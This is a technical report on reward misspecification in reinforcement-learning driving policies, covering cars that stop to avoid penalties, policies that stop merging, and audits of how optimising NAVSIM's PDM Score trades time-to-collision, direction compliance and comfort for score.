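The fall from 34 to 2 was probably a failure of training rather than a severe exploit. With the larger batch, the Roach policy did not drive at all on many routes. This earned it reward for position and direction but lost it reward for speed, so it was not close to the maximum. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. If both runs used the same number of simulated steps, the larger batch also meant a quarter as many updates, so longer training might have helped. In a separate test with Roach's original settings, raising only the learning rate cut the score from 22 to 2.

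The distinction matters because better training helps a policy that is stuck but can make an exploit worse. With CaRL's reward, the driving score rose from 31 to 64 when training used 300 million simulated steps instead of 10 million, and a batch size of 16,384. A drive that completes the route without an infraction earns both the highest reward and the highest driving score, so the two were unlikely to diverge.

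### Cars that barely move

If a reward contains only penalties, the best a policy can do is avoid them all, and it can often do that by standing still. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. The policy trained on it did drive, but only because it had also learned to imitate human drivers, and because vehicles replayed from recordings would hit a car that stood still.

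*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen rewards in CARLA. Two of the policies received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and differed only in the training algorithm. LORD uses a model that compares images with text to penalise scenes that resemble a description of danger. LORD-Speed also rewards speed.

| Reward | Average speed | Distance per drive | Speed at collision | Successful drives |
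|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only (SAC algorithm) | 0.37 km/h | 5 m | 0.24 km/h | 0% |
| Collision penalty only (PPO algorithm) | 0.43 km/h | 15 m | 0.10 km/h | 0% |
| LORD | 0.17 km/h | 45 m | 0.02 km/h | 0% |
| LORD-Speed | 18.9 km/h | 1,783 m | 2.80 km/h | 67% |
| DriveMind | 19.4 km/h | 2,083 m | 0.01 km/h | 97% |

LORD's policy lacked an incentive to move until a speed term was added to its reward. With that term, the policy drove and completed most routes, but its collisions were at higher speed. DriveMind's reward includes a speed term multiplied by factors for lane-keeping and stability. Without this product, its policy averaged 0.58 km/h and completed no drive successfully.

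Another policy that barely moved, averaging 0.20 km/h, had the lowest speed at collision in the comparison, 0.003 km/h. Someone who looked only at collision speed would have chosen it as the safest.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with collisions per episode. During training, the policy with only a collision penalty collided in 8.3 per cent of its episodes, against 19 per cent for the paper's own policy. However, it travelled an average of 14 m per episode, while the paper's policy travelled 1,347 m. Per kilometre, it had 131 collisions and the paper's policy had 1.6. (Dividing the average collision rate by the average distance gives much lower figures, 5.9 and 0.14, but they still differ by a factor of about 40.) LORD also had a low collision rate, 6.3 per cent, but travelled only 111 m per episode.

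The policy with the collision penalty averaged 15.2 km/h, fast enough to cover 14 m in just over 3 seconds, although the team describes it as near-stationary. An episode also ended if the car was more than 3 m from the centre of its lane, which this reward did not penalise. Some of these policies may therefore have avoided collisions by driving off the road.

Some designers now try to prevent reward exploitation in advance. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives points for progress only if there is no collision, and deducts a point if there is one. Its reward includes progress because a planner might otherwise avoid collisions by moving very slowly.

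The penalties in these examples were for collisions or resemblance to danger. None used a conflict measure, though LORD comes closest because it can penalise a dangerous scene before any contact. A TTC penalty without a reward for progress would have the same flaw, because a parked car almost never has a low TTC to a vehicle ahead.

### Larger networks that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as policies become more capable. In one of their simulations, a policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road, and the other cars followed a model of human driving. The true goal was a short average journey time with little acceleration, but the reward replaced journey time with the average speed of all the cars.

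Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway at 20 m/s, and one car that merges slows everyone to 18 m/s. The average speed of the 21 cars is then 18 m/s. If the car stops on the slip road instead, the average is 400 / 21, or about 19 m/s, so a reward based on average speed is higher even though one car never arrives.

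The change came suddenly as the networks grew. The team noticed it because they calculated the true objective separately for each network size and looked at the traffic on either side of the drop. Similarly, when the policy in the traffic simulations could choose its acceleration more precisely, the true return fell while the reward stayed about the same.

The team tested nine flawed rewards, four of them for traffic, and varied the network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks did worse on the true goal with five of the nine rewards. The drop was abrupt with four of those five, including three for traffic: the average-speed reward, one that penalised lane changes too little, and one that measured speed only near the merge. In an aeroplane game, larger networks did better on both the reward and the true goal, although some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at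 the start.

Rewards that contain conflict measures can have the same kinds of flaw as these rewards, which contained none. Rewarding TTC uses a related quantity in place of crash risk, as rewarding average speed did for journey time. A TTC term that covers only the vehicle ahead measures only part of the scene, as the reward for speed near the merge did. Kumar and colleagues' small crash penalty gives one consideration too little weight, as the lane-change reward did.

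### Direct evidence about conflict measures

Most of these policies exploited speed or collision terms, so the case against conflict measures rests partly on analogy. The clearest direct example, also from Jaeger and colleagues, is a car that stops to keep its TTC infinite. They built a second reward to match the score of nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. This reward adds points for progress, TTC, keeping to the speed limit and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2.

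A parked car earns 11 of the 16 points, missing only those for progress. A car that drives well can earn all 16, but a collision ends the episode and forfeits any later reward. Ignoring discounting, driving earns more than parking only if the policy survives for more than 69 per cent of the episode on average. A policy that has just begun to learn will usually crash sooner, so it earns more by staying parked.

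In preliminary experiments, this reward led to worse driving in CARLA. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to the points it gives for not driving, but they report no figures for the decline. In nuPlan itself, the same reward and twice as much training together raised the score from 91.3 to 93.9 out of 100. Each car in nuPlan starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. The simulator, as well as the reward, can therefore affect whether a policy exploits a TTC term.

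CaRL's standard reward also includes TTC, but as a factor that multiplies the progress reward. In CARLA, this factor halves the progress reward for the next 500 steps if a constant-speed forecast of the next second predicts a collision. A parked car earns no reward because it makes no progress.

Simulations in nuPlan last 15 seconds. At first, a policy that finished its route early earned nothing more, so a later collision did not reduce its reward. Policies drove aggressively until the CaRL team awarded 60 of the 100 points for surviving to the end of the simulation. In principle, a car could collect all 60 by standing still, which is the kind of loophole CaRL's reward was meant to close. The trained policy still completed 94 per cent of its routes, perhaps because it started at speed among moving traffic.

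The German Aerospace Center's policy that barely moved also had a TTC term, but its behaviour was more likely a training failure than an exploit. In Abouelazm and colleagues' trial, the risk term, which included TTC, cut collisions but sent more cars off the road. This is the best measured case of a conflict term that may have reduced one risk while increasing another, although the trial did not establish why.

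Evidence of tailgating at matched speed is weaker. Zhu and colleagues' policy kept a short headway because of a separate headway term, and the TTC term did not prevent it. Other designers add a term or a rule for distance, so we can't tell from their trials what a policy would do with TTC alone.

The closest example of a policy passing risk to the car behind comes from Roach, where the cause was a rule for ending episodes and no conflict measure was involved. An episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 m from the lane chosen by a route planner, which changes lanes at fixed points. If another vehicle is in the way, the car has to stop and wait, even on a motorway. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this may cause rear-end collisions but do not report how many it caused.

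### Signs to look for

**Reward rises while progress falls.** If total reward keeps rising as journeys get shorter, that is a strong sign that the policy is exploiting its reward. To detect this, a designer should record each term of the reward separately, along with the distance travelled, the share of routes completed and the number of collisions per kilometre. For a policy like Roach, it would also help to record how much reward the car earned while stationary.

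A policy can exploit its reward even when the reward correlates well with the true objective. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it strongly positive in most of their tests, including some where the policy exploited the reward. Runs of the same policy may differ mainly in how hard the conditions were, and easy conditions raise both the reward and the true objective. In that case, the correlation is little help in judging which of two policies is better, just as comparing junctions is little help in judging which of two drivers is safer.

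**Values bunch just past a threshold.** A threshold penalty produces this sign because a policy gains nothing by going further than the threshold requires. In a hypothetical example, a reward penalises any TTC under 3 seconds, and an analyst records the minimum TTC in 1,000 encounters before and after training.

| Minimum TTC | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2.8 s | 100 | 8 |
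| 2.8 to 3.0 s | 40 | 2 |
| 3.0 to 3.2 s | 45 | 160 |

With a threshold of 3 seconds, conflicts fall by 93 per cent, from 140 to 10, but with a threshold of 3.2 seconds they fall by only 8 per cent, from 185 to 170. The policy may still be safer, because raising a TTC from 1 second to 3.1 seconds is an improvement, but the 93 per cent fall mostly reflects the choice of threshold. The analyst can check this by recounting conflicts with several other thresholds and with a measure that was not in the reward, such as headway.

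**Behaviour changes abruptly with scale.** A reward that worked for a small network may fail for a larger one, and extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted that the cars would stop merging. A designer therefore needs to repeat the evaluation after increasing the network size, the amount of training or the precision of control.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such changes without measuring the true objective. They compared a new policy's choices with those of a small policy that people had checked, in the same situations, and counted a large difference as a sign of an exploit. They then calculated how often each of their three detectors scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. For the cars rewarded for average speed, the detectors achieved 53, 55 and 71 per cent. On a motorway bottleneck they achieved 89, 89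 and 74 per cent, but each fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are rough. A designer could add such a detector to the reward, but training would then optimise the policy against the detector too.

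## Auditing a driving score that contains time-to-collision

A September 2026 study examined what happens when researchers optimise policies for the PDM Score, the composite score of the NAVSIM benchmark. Time-to-collision (TTC) carries 5 of the 12 points in the weighted part of this score, so the study also tests a conflict measure used as an optimisation target.

### How the PDM Score works

The paper that introduced the benchmark, *NAVSIM* (2024), describes scenes taken from 120 hours of recorded driving. In each scene, a policy receives camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It plans a path for the next four seconds and can't correct it afterwards. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along the path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The score for the scene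 is

PDM Score = collision gate × road gate × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the parts as follows.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Collision gate | 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 1 |
| Road gate | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
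| Progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover, up to 1 |
| TTC | 1 if TTC stays above 0.9 s throughout, otherwise 0 |
| Comfort | 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving, otherwise 0 |

PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan simulator competition. The planner used the formula to choose between candidate paths, so it was already optimizing the score before the score became a benchmark.

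### What a failed TTC check costs

The score penalizes a near-collision as much as making no progress. A plan with full progress and good comfort that fails the TTC check scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.583. A plan that makes no progress but passes the TTC and comfort checks scores (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.583.

Because progress and the time-to-collision check have equal weights, a gain of one percentage point in progress offsets a rise of one percentage point in the chance of failing the check. A plan that raises progress from 80 to 90 per cent therefore improves the expected score if it raises the chance of failure by less than 10 percentage points. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes the weighted terms, unlike the gates, as allowing this kind of trade-off.

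The gates are stricter, but extra progress can still offset an at-fault collision. The human drivers in the benchmark's test scenes average 87.5 per cent of the possible progress and score 0.948. A policy with full progress and no other faults would get the same score if it caused an at-fault collision in 5.2 per cent of scenes, which is one scene in 19, or one collision in about 77 seconds of driving. The scenes are harder than ordinary traffic, so this isn't a crash rate for real roads, but it is far too much risk to accept for slightly faster journeys.

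A plan that barely passes the time-to-collision (TTC) check earns as much as one that passes by a wide margin, so a TTC of 1 second scores the same as one of 10 seconds. Yet a car closing at 20 m/s with a TTC of 1 second must brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision, which most cars cannot do. A plan that reaches that state just as the four seconds end can still pass every check.

The TTC check also still misses tailgating at matched speed. It ignores some projected collisions, including those with a vehicle behind the car, and the collision gate does not count being hit from behind as the car's fault. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that traffic behind the car therefore has little influence on the score.

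The choice of scenes also affects what the TTC check can test. The organisers removed scenes in which a car that held its speed and heading scored more than 0.8, because these were too easy. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored less than 0.8. A failed TTC check limits the score to 0.583, so this second rule removed every scene in which the human driver failed it. Human drivers pass the check in 97.9 per cent of scenes in the unfiltered training recordings and in all scenes in the filtered test set. Dauner and colleagues explain that low human scores often come from labelling errors, but the rule also discards any genuine close calls, which are some of the most useful scenes for testing a conflict measure.

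### Progress traded for failed checks

*Vault* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that scores 0.946, against 0.948 for human drivers. During training, the policy generates many paths, keeps those with a perfect score and learns to imitate them alongside the recorded human path. It makes more progress than the human drivers (92.9 per cent against 87.5) but fails more TTC checks (3.6 per cent against none).

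Their variants show the trade-off between progress and TTC more directly. A version that imitated only the human path had 91.8 per cent progress and passed the TTC check in 95.9 per cent of scenes. A version that imitated a single high-scoring path per scene raised progress to 93.0 per cent but lowered the pass rate to 94.7 per cent. These opposite changes of 1.2 points cancel out in the formula, so the score hardly moved, from 0.939 to 0.938, although the second version also had more at-fault collisions. The full method, which imitates several high-scoring paths as well as the human one, did better than the human-path version on both progress and TTC, so training towards the score doesn't always reduce the TTC pass rate.

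*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a network that generates a path for a requested score. High-scoring paths often lie at the edge of a pass-or-fail limit, and a network that produces smoothly varying paths can easily overshoot it. When the team requested higher scores from an early version, the paths became more aggressive and the results got worse. As one remedy, they replaced the pass-or-fail TTC label in training with the projected collision time at every moment of the path. The new label captures how close each path comes to a collision, although the benchmark still awards only a pass or a fail.

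### What the score omits

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether a higher PDM Score still means better driving after optimisation, a question prompted by Goodhart's law. The audit measured aspects of driving that the score leaves out, using versions of published policies from before and after optimisation.

ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD were trained first to imitate human drivers and then with reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used the PDM Score itself as the reward. Qwen-Drive's reward weighted progress, TTC and comfort in the ratio 6:4:2 and added points for staying close to the recorded human path. For DiffusionDrive, the audit compared version 1, which imitates people, with version 2, which adds reinforcement learning. While driving, TOAD searches for the path with the highest predicted score, without retraining its network.

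The table gives results on NAVSIM's test set before and after optimisation. Heading jitter measures how unsteadily a planned path turns. Each plan has eight points half a second apart, and jitter is the sum of the differences between each change of heading and the next. It is zero for a steady bend and high for a weaving path. Direction compliance is 1 for a car that keeps to its own side of the road.

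| Policy | PDM Score | Heading jitter (radians) | Direction compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.980 → 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.987 → 0.985 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.981 → 0.968 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
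| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.969 → 0.965 |

Chance could explain TOAD's gain in score and Qwen-Drive's fall in direction compliance. The other changes are statistically supported.

NAVSIM records direction compliance but gives it no weight in the score. To test the effect, Zhu, Qu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths in 37 scenes. In each pair, one path followed the route and the other ran at the same speed but up to 3.5 m to the side, which took it into the oncoming lane. They kept only pairs in which both paths passed the two gates, made almost the same progress and had identical TTC and comfort results. The wrong-way paths travelled an average of 8.80 m against the direction of traffic, yet the average score differed by only 0.00002.

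TTC does not make up for the missing term, because it depends on another vehicle being close. If the car and an oncoming vehicle both travel at 15 m/s, they are only 27 m apart when the TTC reaches 0.9 seconds. A car in an empty oncoming lane passes the TTC check however long it stays there.

When the team rescored the same paths with direction as a third gate, the wrong-way paths lost 0.797 points on average. They also report losses of 0.157 and 0.278 when direction instead joins the weighted average with a weight of 2 or 5. (The first figure looks wrong, since a term with 2 of 14 points can't change the score by more than 0.143.)

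Direction compliance fell by about one percentage point or less for the policies in the table. They did not become wrong-way drivers, but the falls are still a warning because the score rose at the same time. TOAD's search is a more controlled example because the network stays the same throughout. On a set of difficult scenes, one round of search raised the PDM Score of the candidate with the best predicted score by 0.008, while its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. When TOAD chooses which path to drive, it also penalises discomfort and distance from its starting proposals. After ten rounds, the path it chose had a direction compliance of 0.931, against 0.906 for the candidate with the best predicted score.

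### What the thresholds hide

A term that almost every plan passes does little to distinguish plans. Plans failed the comfort term in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14 per cent), so nearly every plan receives its 2 points. Zhu, Qu and colleagues also examined the 800 candidate paths that the second version of DiffusionDrive generates for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDM Score, with an average of about 147 candidates per tie. Heading jitter averaged 0.43 radians for the steadiest tied path and 7.29 for the least steady, yet a policy would receive the same score for either.

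The team replaced the pass-or-fail comfort check with three alternatives that also measure how far a plan stays below each limit. DiffusionDrive's second version still outscored the first, but under the strictest alternative it kept only 65 per cent of its lead on one set of scenes and 75 per cent on another. The pass-or-fail check had therefore exaggerated the improvement.

Comfort can get worse without failing the check, as it did with Plan-R1, a policy for nuPlan. After reinforcement learning, its average peak in forward or backward jerk rose by 18 per cent in replayed traffic and by 24 per cent in traffic that reacts to the car. The share of drives that passed the comfort check fell by less than one percentage point in each case.

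TTC scoring has the same kind of flat region, since every value above 0.9 seconds earns full points. But the audit did not rescore plans with a graded TTC term or measure how close the optimised plans came to the limit. Counting TTC values just above 0.9 seconds before and after optimisation would test for the bunching that threshold penalties can cause.

### What the controller smooths away

NAVSIM scores the path that a simulated controller drives when following a policy's planned path, rather than the planned path itself. The controller cannot reproduce every sudden change of speed or direction, so a policy can plan rough motion and receive the score for a smoother drive.

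With reinforcement learning, for example, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated drive. The maximum distance between the planned and driven positions in each scene also grew, from an average of 0.58 m to 0.89 m.

To check how much the roughness affects the score, Zhu, Qu and colleagues edited the plans and scored them again. Averaging neighbouring points in DiffusionDrive's plans removed 70 per cent of the heading jitter on one set of scenes and 74 per cent on another. The PDM Score changed by −0.003 and +0.007, and chance could explain both changes. They also smoothed the speed in Qwen-Drive's plans without altering the route. The largest planned change of speed fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and the score fell by 0.0002.

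So the optimisation made these plans rougher but barely lowered their score. It isn't clear that it made the driving worse, because a controller is meant to turn a rough plan into a smooth drive. The danger is that the policy comes to depend on this particular controller.

### The same policies with another execution method

The audit tested this dependence in WorldEngine, a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves, so that a policy can replan. Each policy drove the same 288 scenes, selected from those where a different policy had failed. It replanned every half second for four seconds, while other traffic moved as recorded.

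The team executed the plans in two ways. In the first, called tracking here, NAVSIM's controller and car model follow the plan. In the second, playback, the simulator places the car at exactly the position and speed planned for half a second later. The first plan in each scene and the scoring were the same under both methods.

| Policy | Tracking: before → after | Change | Playback: before → after | Change |
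|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

Reinforcement learning helped both ReCogDrive policies and Qwen-Drive under tracking but harmed them under playback. These effects are far too large to be due to chance. Under tracking, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 before training to 27 after it. Under playback, the number rose from 26 to 111.

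Rough plans alone don't explain the reversal. When the team fixed Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, so that the policy could not replan, switching from tracking to playback changed the trained policy's score by only 0.005. The reversal therefore seems to depend on repeated replanning. An invented example shows how this can happen:

1. A car is travelling at 5 m/s. Its plan is to reach 7 m/s after half a second and then slow to 6 m/s.
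2. Playback sets the car's speed to 7 m/s after half a second, exactly as planned.
3. The policy now makes a new plan, which speeds up to 9 m/s before slowing down.
4. The car reaches 9 m/s at the moment when the first plan had it slowing to 6 m/s. The next plan speeds up again.

Every plan includes a slowdown that the car never carries out. After training, each new Qwen-Drive plan raised the speed that the previous plan had predicted for the same moment, by an average of 2.17 m/s under playback and 0.58 m/s under tracking. Before training, new plans lowered it slightly under both methods. In one scene from an earlier set of playback runs, the trained policy accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction. The untrained version stopped, then drove on safely.

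Playback doesn't model what a car can physically do, so these losses can't be used to predict performance on real roads. Zhu, Qu and colleagues also caution that they have not established which part of the controller's smoothing matters, and that the test covered only short, difficult scenes with replayed traffic. Even so, a developer who connects such a policy to a different controller can't assume the gain will remain, and needs to repeat the comparison.

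### A policy that improved on most measures

Optimising the score does not always cause these side effects. NoRD's PDM Score rose by 0.108, the largest gain in the audit's comparison, while its heading jitter fell and its direction compliance rose. It kept its gain under both execution methods.

Part of the reason may be that NoRD started from a low level. Its plans failed one of the two gates in 18 per cent of scenes before reinforcement learning and in 8 per cent afterwards. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road improves both the score and the driving. Even after training, NoRD scored 0.846, less than ReCogDrive-2B scored before training, so NoRD may not yet have reached the point where further gains come from exploits.

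NoRD also chooses its plans from a fixed set of paths based on human driving, which may prevent it from weaving. TOAD's penalties could explain why it gained under both methods. Zhu, Qu and colleagues regard both explanations as untested because nobody has trained the same policies without these restrictions.

NoRD's progress term rose by 0.091 with training, even though its plans became 0.66 m shorter on average and its planned speed fell by 0.16 m/s. The average rose because more plans passed the gates, and a plan that fails a gate gets zero for progress. Among the plans that passed, progress was almost unchanged, at 0.846 before training and 0.847 after. Auditors should therefore check how many plans passed the gates before attributing a rise in the progress term to bolder driving.

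### Changes in the TTC term itself

The audit's main findings concern the score's missing direction term, its lenient comfort check and the controller. They don't show that a policy exploited TTC, but the audit's appendices report how often policies passed the TTC check. The first two columns come from the WorldEngine test. The last column gives the change in percentage points on artificial scenes from a newer version of NAVSIM.

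| Policy | Tracking: before → after | Playback: before → after | Newer NAVSIM scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90% → 91% | 90% → 80% | −0.1 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 91% → 91% | 91% → 85% | −0.3 |
| Qwen-Drive | 93% → 98% | 96% → 74% | +0.5 |
| NoRD | 89% → 91% | 91% → 91% | +2.2 |
| TOAD | 95% → 97% | 94% → 96% | not tested |

Under tracking, the TTC pass rate stayed the same or rose slightly, and one percentage point is about three of the 288 scenes. The large falls under playback mostly accompany collisions. Qwen-Drive's average for the collision gate fell from 0.96 to 0.75, almost exactly as much as its TTC pass rate. TTC is usually low just before a collision, so many of the new TTC failures were probably collisions. The collision gate already sets the score to zero for an at-fault collision with another road user, so the TTC term adds nothing in those scenes.

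Plan-R1 provides a more direct test, because TTC has half the weight in the averaged part of its reward. After reinforcement learning, its overall nuPlan score rose by 0.034 in replayed traffic and by 0.067 in reactive traffic. Its TTC pass rate went from 90.1 to 90.2 per cent in replayed traffic and from 88.8 to 90.2 per cent in reactive traffic, but neither change is statistically supported. The changes in at-fault collisions are not statistically supported either. The score rose because the policy stayed on the road more often, made more progress and kept to the speed limit. These are real improvements, but someone who saw only the total score might conclude that the policy had become safer around other road users, which the data do not establish.

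### What the extended score repaired

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, released a second version of NAVSIM with an Extended PDM Score, or EPDMS. The formula, as given in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), is

EPDMS = collision × road × direction × traffic light × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

The first four terms are gates, so driving on the wrong side of the road or running a red light can now reduce the score to zero. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that lane keeping penalises driving too far from the centre of the lane for a long time, except at intersections. Extended comfort compares the motions resulting from two consecutive plans and fails if they differ too much. It is meant to detect constant changes of plan, which the original score can't detect because it uses only one plan per scene.

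The original score also penalised a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver had broken in the same scene, a fault that *SafeDrive* (2026) points out. The extended score waives the penalty in such cases, so a plan is not penalised for briefly crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle if the human did the same. But the waiver also covers TTC. If the human driver failed the TTC check, every plan for that scene passes it, whether the human had a good reason or drove too close.

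A change to this rule can change the score even when the driving stays the same. Xing and colleagues scored their policy at 88.3 out of 100 with the original version of the evaluation program and 91.2 with the corrected version. They attribute the difference to the scoring, so only results from the same version can be compared fairly.

The new benchmark also has two stages. The first is a four-second plan from a recorded scene, as before, except that other vehicles now react to the car. The second starts from artificial scenes with generated camera images, placed around the point where the human driver was four seconds later. This tests whether a policy can recover from its own deviations. The evaluation program weights each artificial scene by

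exp(−d² / 0.2)

where d is the distance in metres between its starting point and the end of the first plan. A starting point 1 m away gets less than 1 per cent of the weight of one at the exact spot, so the nearest few count for almost everything. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the program then multiplies the first-stage score by the weighted average from the second stage. A policy that scores 0.8 in both stages therefore gets 0.64.

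Zhu, Qu and colleagues first applied the new formula to the old plans, using a single stage. ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to 0.003, which could be chance. They then ran four of the policies through the full two-stage test.

| Policy | EPDMS: before → after | Extended comfort passed, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.278 → 0.270 | 76% → 33% |
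| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.263 → 0.255 | 77% → 20% |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.303 → 0.306 | 81% → 34% |
| NoRD | 0.178 → 0.257 | 60% → 65% |

Only NoRD's gain in EPDMS is statistically supported. The other three policies had clearly improved on the original score, but those gains did not carry over to EPDMS. The steep fall in extended comfort shows that their consecutive plans had become much less consistent, as the playback test also suggested. All of these scores are low for the benchmark, where the policy in *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) led the public ranking in April 2026 with 0.555.

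None of these policies was trained on the extended score, so the test shows that the extended score detects some side effects of optimising the original score, but not how policies will behave when they optimise the extended one. TOAD provides a little evidence about that behaviour. When its search target included direction, direction compliance on the recorded scenes rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994, although the network and the other weights also differed from those in the earlier test.

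The extension fixed few of the problems with TTC. The check is still pass or fail, so a narrow margin earns as much as a wide one. The two plans compared earlier still tie, now at 11/16 (0.688), although one makes full progress and fails the TTC check while the other makes no progress and passes. The new terms also reduce the penalty for a failed check from 0.417 to 0.313 points. A simulated controller still smooths the plans before the benchmark scores them.

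Many researchers also still use the original score. *ReactDrive* (November 2026) reports it with the default weights and lists direction compliance separately, so readers can at least check whether one rose while the other fell. In *S²Planner*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) caution that their PDM Score does not show how the policy would perform in traffic that reacts to it.

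## Deciding whether the trained policy is safer

Training a policy on a conflict measure should improve that measure, so an improvement shows only that training worked, not that the policy is safer. For example, Zhu and colleagues penalised low TTCs when training their car-following policy and then found that low TTCs had become rarer.

The circularity matters because training moves a policy towards any behaviour that scores well on the measure, including behaviour that scores well only because the measure underestimates its risk.

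A designer therefore needs evidence of a kind the policy was not directly trained to optimise. Possible sources, roughly from least to most expensive, are measures left out of the reward, tests in traffic that reacts or behaves unusually, a second simulator or benchmark, and crash counts on the road.

### Why the old crash ratio cannot be reused

Training that cuts conflicts by 80 per cent may not cut crashes by 80 per cent. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 conflicts and 0.05 crashes per million km before training. Of those crashes, 0.03 per million km begin with a conflict that the measure counts, and the other 0.02 happen without one, as when a car slides off a bend.

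| Per million km | Before training | After training, by the old ratio | After training, by type of crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Crashes that begin with a counted conflict | 0.03 | – | 0.006 |
| Other crashes | 0.02 | – | 0.020 |
| All crashes | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The old ratio of 5 crashes per 100,000 conflicts gives a prediction of 0.01 crashes after training. This is too low, because reducing conflicts prevents only the crashes that begin with a conflict. Those crashes fall by 80 per cent, while the others continue at the same rate. Total crashes therefore fall by 48 per cent to 0.026, which is 2.6 times the prediction, and the ratio rises to 13 crashes per 100,000 conflicts.

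This calculation assumes that each remaining conflict is as dangerous as before. If training mostly removed mild conflicts, and the remaining ones were twice as likely to end in a crash, the total would be 0.032. New kinds of crash would also add to the total. For example, a policy that brakes more often to keep its TTC high may get hit from behind more often, and 0.024 extra rear-end crashes per million km would cancel the benefit.

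To correct the prediction, the designer needs to know what share of crashes begin with a counted conflict, which requires recordings of crashes. That share also changes with training, falling from 60 to 23 per cent in the example.

### Measures left out of the reward

The easiest check is to calculate other conflict measures from drives the designer has already recorded. Each is useful only if it can get worse while the rewarded measure improves. Required deceleration (DRAC) is a poor choice for a policy trained on time to collision (TTC), because it depends only on TTC and the closing speed. If the policy keeps its TTC above 3 seconds and never closes at more than 10 m/s, its DRAC cannot exceed 1.7 m/s², so a low DRAC follows from the training and adds no evidence that the policy is safer.

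Headway is a better choice because it reveals tailgating even when both cars are travelling at the same speed, as does the gap that would remain if both braked to a stop. The TTC of the driver behind and the number of hard-braking events cover other dangers. The designer should compare all these measures per kilometre and alongside average speed, since a policy can improve most conflict measures by driving slowly or hardly at all.

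A measure is no longer independent once someone uses it to choose between policies. Suppose a designer trains 20 equally safe versions and counts conflicts for each with a measure that was not in the reward. If the expected count is 100, the counts will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 81 on average. That version appears 19 per cent better than average, but a new test would probably give about 100. Using the measure to decide when to stop training creates the same problem, so the designer should reserve at least one measure or set of scenes for the final comparison.

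A stricter conflict term does not guarantee fewer collisions. In Distelzweig and colleagues' adjustable network, the cautious driver has a much higher TTC threshold than the normal driver and half its speed limit, but both had similarly few collisions in rule-based traffic. The cautious driver braked or accelerated harshly more often, which the researchers attribute to its low speed limit and its constant adjustments to keep a wide gap.

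### Traffic the policy has not met

In self-play, one policy controls every car in the simulator, so it learns to drive among cars that yield, merge and brake as it does. It may come to depend on those habits, and a test in the same traffic would not reveal this.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested for this problem in May 2026 with the BehaviorBench benchmark. They trained a policy by self-play, then tested it with different traffic in 1,000 busy scenes and 1,000 random ones. The table shows the share of scenes in which the policy was at fault for a collision.

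| What controlled the other vehicles | Busy scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of policy it had trained with | 0.5% | 0.3% |
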